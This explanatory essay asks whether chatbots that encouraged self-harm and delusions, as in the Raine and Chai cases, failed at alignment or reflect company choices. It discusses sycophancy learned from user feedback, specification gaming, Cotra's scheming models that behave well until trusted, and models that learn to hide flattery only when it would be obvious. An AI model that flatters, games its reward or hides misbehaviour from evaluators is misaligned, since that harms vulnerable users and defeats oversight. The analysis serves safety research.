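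The suspicion is reasonable, but the public evidence falls well short of proof. Nobody outside the company knows which version Pierre used or whether it selected replies for engagement. Chai's paper describes no safety training for its chatbot, which might have written the same things without any reward model. The app also attracted people looking for companionship, who may have been at greater risk from the start. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) reported that Pierre had a history of psychological difficulties. When the newspaper's reporters posed as a depressed user, a character on the app first tried to cheer them up and then, a few messages later, encouraged suicide. This confirms that the chatbot could behave this way but doesn't explain why.

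### Other ways a chatbot could learn this

Chatbots' tendency to agree with users may come partly from pretraining. People who write to each other often agree, and a model that predicts human text will reproduce the pattern. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them, including models that had not been trained on human preferences. If pretraining does contribute, a developer who never collected user ratings could still end up with a sycophantic chatbot.

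Paid reviewers can also reward sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five leading assistants. In the comparisons that developers use to train reward models, reviewers were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Reviewers and reward models both sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

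This helps explain why Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in models from so many companies. They tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the thumbs-up reward that OpenAI added in April 2025 cannot have caused its sycophancy. Training on users' choices between pairs of replies is still a possible cause, because OpenAI reportedly used it before releasing GPT-4o.

Feedback from paid reviewers and feedback from users should affect a model's behavior differently, though. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the reviewer who will grade it, so it can learn only the kinds of flattery that work on reviewers in general. Users, by contrast, reveal a lot about themselves as they write. If a chatbot encouraged only its most dependent users, that would therefore be evidence of training on user feedback, but it could learn to flatter everyone equally from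 either source.

Role-play is another possible explanation, and it fits Chai's app better than ChatGPT. A model tuned on fiction will continue a dark story in the same tone, and the app's characters included a "possessive girlfriend." Eliza's professions of love and jealousy read like lines from a melodrama. The model could have produced them by staying in character, without having learned that encouragement pleased users. The two explanations can overlap, because Chai chose fiction as training data to make the chatbot more captivating.

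Finally, safeguards may weaken as a conversation grows longer. A chatbot writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it, including its own earlier messages. After weeks of intimate and gloomy exchanges, another reply in the same tone fits the conversation better than a sudden insistence on outside help. Safety training on short exchanges may do little to prepare a model for this, which would help explain OpenAI's admission about long conversations and GPT-4o's lower scores in longer tests.

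*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers, tracked how the models' responses changed turn by turn in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another model played a user caught up in delusions or conspiracy theories. In ChatGPT's ordinary interface, GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn. It also flattered users, escalated the drama, reinforced delusions or gave harmful advice about three times as much as GPT-5. But OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of user feedback. The conversations were also very short compared with Raine's, which went on for months, and none of the scenarios concerned self-harm.

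Safeguards can weaken over a long conversation even if a model was never rewarded for user approval. Training on approval can also cause harm without a long conversation, since the models in therapy-talk learned to encourage users in a single reply. The two problems could make each other worse, because a model that has learned to go along with its user would go along with darker ideas as the user's messages become darker. None of these experiments compared otherwise identical models, with and without training on user approval, in long conversations about suicide.

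## Do alignment researchers count these harms as alignment failures?

Several prominent alignment researchers count these harms as alignment failures. Critics in psychiatry and technology policy reply that OpenAI made a commercial choice and should be held responsible for it. Others accept both points, because a badly chosen training target is one way alignment can fail, and commercial pressure can explain why a company chose it.

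### Soares and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. It argues that AI smarter than people at every intellectual task would wipe out humanity. Soares told the Guardian that chatbots driving teenagers to suicide is "not a behaviour the creators wanted" (Milmo, 2025, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*). He called the Raine case "the seed of a problem" that would become catastrophic in more capable systems.

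The Raines could agree with the first remark, since their case is about what OpenAI chose to build and what it knew. Soares needs a further argument to show that the chatbot's conduct came from a failure to control the model rather than from a target OpenAI chose.

MIRI makes that argument in *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), part of the book's online supplement. It concerns people who developed delusions while talking to chatbots, such as a mechanic who came to believe he had brought ChatGPT to life. MIRI stresses that chatbots can explain why feeding a delusion is wrong and then feed it anyway, and that they kept doing so for months after companies tried to stop it.

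Allan Brooks, for example, fell into a delusion while talking to one chatbot and escaped it partly by consulting another. The second chatbot, which had no access to the earlier conversation, quickly identified the first one's claims as baseless. But New York Times journalists later found that it could be drawn into the same kind of talk.

MIRI considers the objection that, with so many people using ChatGPT, some would have become psychotic without it. In response, it imagines a man named John who agrees that flattering a friend on the verge of psychosis is dangerous, but does it anyway. MIRI argues that John behaves badly however fragile his friends are, and that nobody should give him great power. The comparison is sound as a point about ChatGPT's conduct, but it doesn't address whether ChatGPT caused anyone's psychosis.

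MIRI attributes these harms to training, which it says produces "brittle proxies" of the intended goal, meaning tendencies that match what developers want in familiar situations but not in others. It does not think that chatbots plan to make people psychotic. ChatGPT does not, for instance, persuade rich users to pay vulnerable people to chat more, as it might if it had such a plan.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring what guides a model's replies from what it can explain. A chatbot may state a rule correctly when asked and still fail to apply it after a conversation has gradually drifted into fantasy. The second chatbot in the Brooks case assessed the claims correctly when it encountered them fresh, but not when it was already in such a conversation. It could have failed to recognize the situation, which is a less sinister explanation than MIRI's summary that the AI "just doesn't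 care."

### From delusions to self-harm

The argument that models "know better" is stronger for self-harm than for delusions. Delusions often build gradually, with no single message marking the change, whereas people tend to mention suicide explicitly. ChatGPT's replies to Raine acknowledged what he was planning. OpenAI's wishes are also clearer, since its ban on encouraging self-harm was stricter than its rule against flattery.

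The argument from persistence applies less well to self-harm. MIRI's evidence that developers tried to fix a problem and failed concerns flattery and delusions between April and August 2025. It does not show that OpenAI tried comparably hard to stop its chatbots from encouraging self-harm and failed.

A chatbot can feed a delusion just by agreeing with the user, but some of what the Raines allege, such as providing information about suicide methods, looks more like ordinary helpfulness with a request the model should have refused. Explaining why models flatter people would therefore not fully account for the conduct they allege.

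### The case that OpenAI made a product decision

*Misguided Values of AI Companies and the Consequences for Patients* (2025), a commentary in Psychiatric Times, argues that companies deliberately built in sycophancy to keep people using their products, so it "is not a bug" or a sign that training went wrong. Its main example is OpenAI's release of HH over internal objections, from which it concludes that growth wins whenever it conflicts with safety.

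There is considerable evidence that OpenAI tolerated flattery for the sake of growth, but little that anyone set out to produce it. OpenAI prohibited it in its own rules, and some of it may come from pretraining.

Camille Carlton, policy director at the Center for Humane Technology, comes closest to charging that talk of misalignment shifts blame from the company to the model. In *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions*, Carlton (2025) argued that companies cannot advertise a technology that will transform humanity and then "hide behind purported design 'limitations'" when it hurts people. Carlton, who served as a technical expert in the Raine and Garcia suits, pointed out that ChatGPT shuts down requests for copyrighted material. Carlton thinks OpenAI could have protected suicidal users too but did not make it a priority.

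This is a strong argument about the software around the model. If OpenAI's moderation system flagged hundreds of Raine's messages and nothing happened, the company's decisions about how to use the flags explain why, without any theory of what ChatGPT learned. The comparison with copyright is weaker for ChatGPT's replies, since it is easier to train a model to refuse a request than to support someone safely over months.

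Some proposals treat these harms as an ordinary product safety problem. Georgetown Law (2025) published recommendations that include recalling chatbots when a firm cannot curb dangerous sycophancy, naming executives responsible for the problem, and separating safety decisions from efforts to raise revenue. Regulators could take these steps without knowing why a model flatters people, just as they can recall a car before anyone understands why its brakes fail. But the cause still matters, because a company that recalls one model and trains its successor on the same target may get the same behavior.

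Calling the behavior misaligned need not excuse the company. A manufacturer that sells a machine it cannot control is responsible for selling it. MIRI is harsher than most consumer advocates, concluding that AI companies are not up to the task of alignment at all. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* reports that Moore, a researcher who studied such conversations, thinks developers probably never intended or imagined these uses. Moore and colleagues still want lawmakers to treat alignment as a public-health issue, with new standards and more openness about how companies tune their models.

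One risk of calling an AI "misaligned" is that it can suggest a machine with a will of its own, even when the model did exactly what its training rewarded and the mistake was in the reward.

### Cotra's sycophants and the view that it is both

Alignment researchers described this kind of mistake years before GPT-4o. In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra compared training a powerful model to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave in a trial, and three kinds of candidate can pass it: "Saints," who want to help; "Sycophants," who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; and "Schemers," who behave well until they have the job and can pursue their own plans.

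Cotra uses "Sycophant" for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. Such a model causes harm because people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them or that only look good. In one of Cotra's examples, a journalism model earns approval when many people read its articles, so it learns to invent outrageous stories. Its objective is an engagement metric, so Cotra treated a commercially attractive target as a route to misalignment rather than an alternative to it.

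GPT-4o does not fit the description exactly. Cotra was writing about much more capable systems, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o pursued approval as a goal. It may just have learned a habit of agreeing. Cotra noted that optimists about alignment expect advanced models to act largely out of habit or to have only short-term goals. She added that they find the comparison with human job applicants too anthropomorphic.

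Researchers have since disagreed about what to call sycophancy in language models. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that some class it as "specification gaming," in which a model learns unintended behavior that its training rewards, and others as "agreeableness bias." One pair of researchers switched from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that the training process itself teaches models to seek approval, so developers have to change the training objective because better instructions will not be enough.

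*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses "misalignment" in the same broad way, though it does not discuss self-harm. It describes models that, on tasks that are hard to check, do what scores well in training. The post attributes this mainly to poor incentives in reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward some responses over others. It counts the behavior as misalignment even though it finds no coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage. By that standard, a chatbot could be misaligned merely because its developer rewarded the wrong thing.

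Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher whom Fortune quoted before the rollback, faulted both GPT-4o and OpenAI for separate failures. His *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* describes ChatGPT as encouraging delusions and self-harm and "disobeying OpenAI's goals," and says that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy but did not.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, put more weight on the company's choices. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) quoted his view that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement." In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he argued that rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings, or choosing versions by A/B test, will predictably produce sycophancy. He also warned that a model rewarded often enough for flattery may develop a general drive to flatter, which would be very hard to remove. If he is right, a commercial decision can cause an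 alignment problem that remains even after the company reverses the decision.

The same post quotes Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023. Shear argued that the source of the reward matters because a model that exploits a flawed math test will produce faulty answers, which is a nuisance, but a model that exploits a reward based on users' reactions will learn to manipulate users.

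*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* applies the same diagnosis to suicide. It traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and suggests that the model was a major driver of suicides and delusions even after the rollback. Those ratings came too late to explain Raine's case, so the explanation would have to rely on earlier kinds of user feedback in that case.

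### The argument from persistence

In its supplement, MIRI treats the fact that sycophancy continued for months after April 2025 as evidence that developers could not control their models. How strong that evidence is depends on how hard the developers were trying. John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, wrote that outsiders could not tell whether the companies were taking "all reasonable steps," which he considered the bad news, or were merely incompetent. Flattery that survived a company's best efforts would suggest that alignment is difficult, but if the company made little effort, its priorities would be the simpler explanation.

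OpenAI's efforts in spring 2025 were mixed. It withdrew HH quickly but replaced it with a version that Altman had also called too sycophantic. It had a commercial reason to move slowly, too, since developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy when it makes people use a product more, as Cheng and colleagues observed.

It would therefore be unsurprising for sycophancy to persist, whether because it was hard to train away or because OpenAI was reluctant to disappoint the users who liked it. Suppose it had an 80 percent chance of lasting through the summer under the first explanation and a 70 percent chance under the second. Someone who began with even odds would end up only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53 percent, confident in the first. These numbers are invented, but any pair of similar numbers gives a similarly weak result.

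OpenAI later reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent with GPT-5, released in August 2025, on prompts designed to elicit them. Its method included training the model on examples that would normally lead it to agree too readily, and teaching it not to. This counts against the strongest version of MIRI's claim, that companies could not reduce the behavior even when they tried.

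In its supplement, MIRI predicts that companies will eventually suppress sycophancy, the visible symptom, but that the underlying cause will remain and produce other strange behavior. That may be right, but it makes the argument lopsided. If continued sycophancy is evidence that companies cannot control their models, a large reduction must be at least some evidence that they can.

Adler gave a reason for caution about the lower figure. He told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that training a model not to flatter people might instead teach it not to flatter them "when it'll be obvious." Cotra raised the same worry in 2021. After developers penalize bad behavior, a model may become honest or may get better at hiding bad behavior, and the two outcomes can look alike from outside. Tests with prompts like those used in training are especially poor at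 distinguishing them.

The engagement reading is also compatible with improvement, because flattery that brings bad press and lawsuits stops being good for business. OpenAI admitted when it launched GPT-5 that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, though it said the new model delivered other gains. Many users found GPT-5 cold. Their complaints led OpenAI to partly restore the previous model within 24 hours, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?*

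Psychiatric Times took OpenAI's later moves to make ChatGPT friendlier again as further proof that engagement came first. The moves suggest that the company was unwilling to lose these users. They are much weaker evidence of why GPT-4o had behaved as it did, since a company might bring back a popular model regardless of what caused its faults.

The retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 also fits both explanations. Officials reportedly had difficulty containing the model's harms, which is what MIRI would expect if the tendency behind them was deeply learned. But the model had so few users left that a company concerned only with growth also had little reason to keep it.

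More recent figures show that sycophancy persists and varies by subject. In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported sycophantic behavior in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, in a passage quoted by Willison. Anthropic described these subjects as exceptions. Its figures come from conversations about personal guidance and OpenAI's from prompts meant to provoke sycophancy, so comparing them doesn't show which company's models flatter people more. Neither set measures encouragement of self-harm, and a model could do well on either problem while doing badly on the other.

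### How would the reward score the harmful replies?

A misspecified objective and a generalization failure are both forms of misalignment, but they make different predictions about the reward signal. Take a conversation, *c*, in which the model encouraged self-harm, and write a safe reply that it could have given instead. Then calculate

D = R(c, harmful reply) − R(c, safe reply),

where R is the total reward that the developer used in training. If D is positive, the objective was misspecified. If D is negative, training would have penalized the harmful reply, and the likeliest explanation is a generalization failure.

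Cotra's post gives a simple example of how this happens. Suppose a developer trains a model to recognize an invented object called a "thneeb," using only pictures of red ones. A model that looks for the right shape and a model that looks for red would both get every training picture right, and would differ only when shown a thneeb of another color or a red object of another shape. In the same way, "support what the user says" and "do what is good for the user" may lead to the same reply in most everyday chats, but to opposite replies when the user wants to die.

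The two explanations also predict different effects if a developer trained the model further on many long conversations with suicidal users and kept the same reward. If the objective was misspecified, the model would encourage self-harm more often. If the problem was generalization, the model would do so less often, because the training would now penalize it. Developers could test this with simulated users, without exposing anyone to the resulting model.

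A mixture is also possible. The reward might favor validation in everyday conversations and penalize encouragement of suicide, but the habit of validating might still spread to conversations about suicide. The therapy-talk experiment found that habits can spread between topics in this way. Comparing replies in several settings would help distinguish the possibilities.

| Setting | D if the reward favors harm throughout | D if the reward is sound but the model generalizes badly | D if validation spreads from everyday chats |
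|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday quarrel (validating vs. candid reply) | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Single message about suicide | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Months of messages about suicide | Positive | Negative | Negative |

The comparison has to use the total reward. A thumbs-up signal might favor a harmful reply even when the safety signals outweigh it, so a developer who looked only at user feedback would wrongly conclude that the whole objective was at fault. The longest conversations need extra care, because a reward model trained on short exchanges may score them unreliably. If D were negative for single messages but positive after months of them, the reward model would have generalized badly, and the chatbot could have learned the wrong behavior from its scores.

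The test would show what training favored, but not why the company chose that reward or released one version over another. A positive D could result from pressure to increase usage or from an honest mistake about what users' ratings meant.

OpenAI's postmortem suggests that D was positive for flattery in the April update, but OpenAI has published no such scores for self-harm. It also rewarded safety and compliance with its rules, so the total reward probably penalized open encouragement of suicide, at least in short exchanges. That makes the mixed explanation plausible. If it is correct, training ChatGPT to handle conversations about suicide better would help, but the reward would still teach it to validate users in other conversations.
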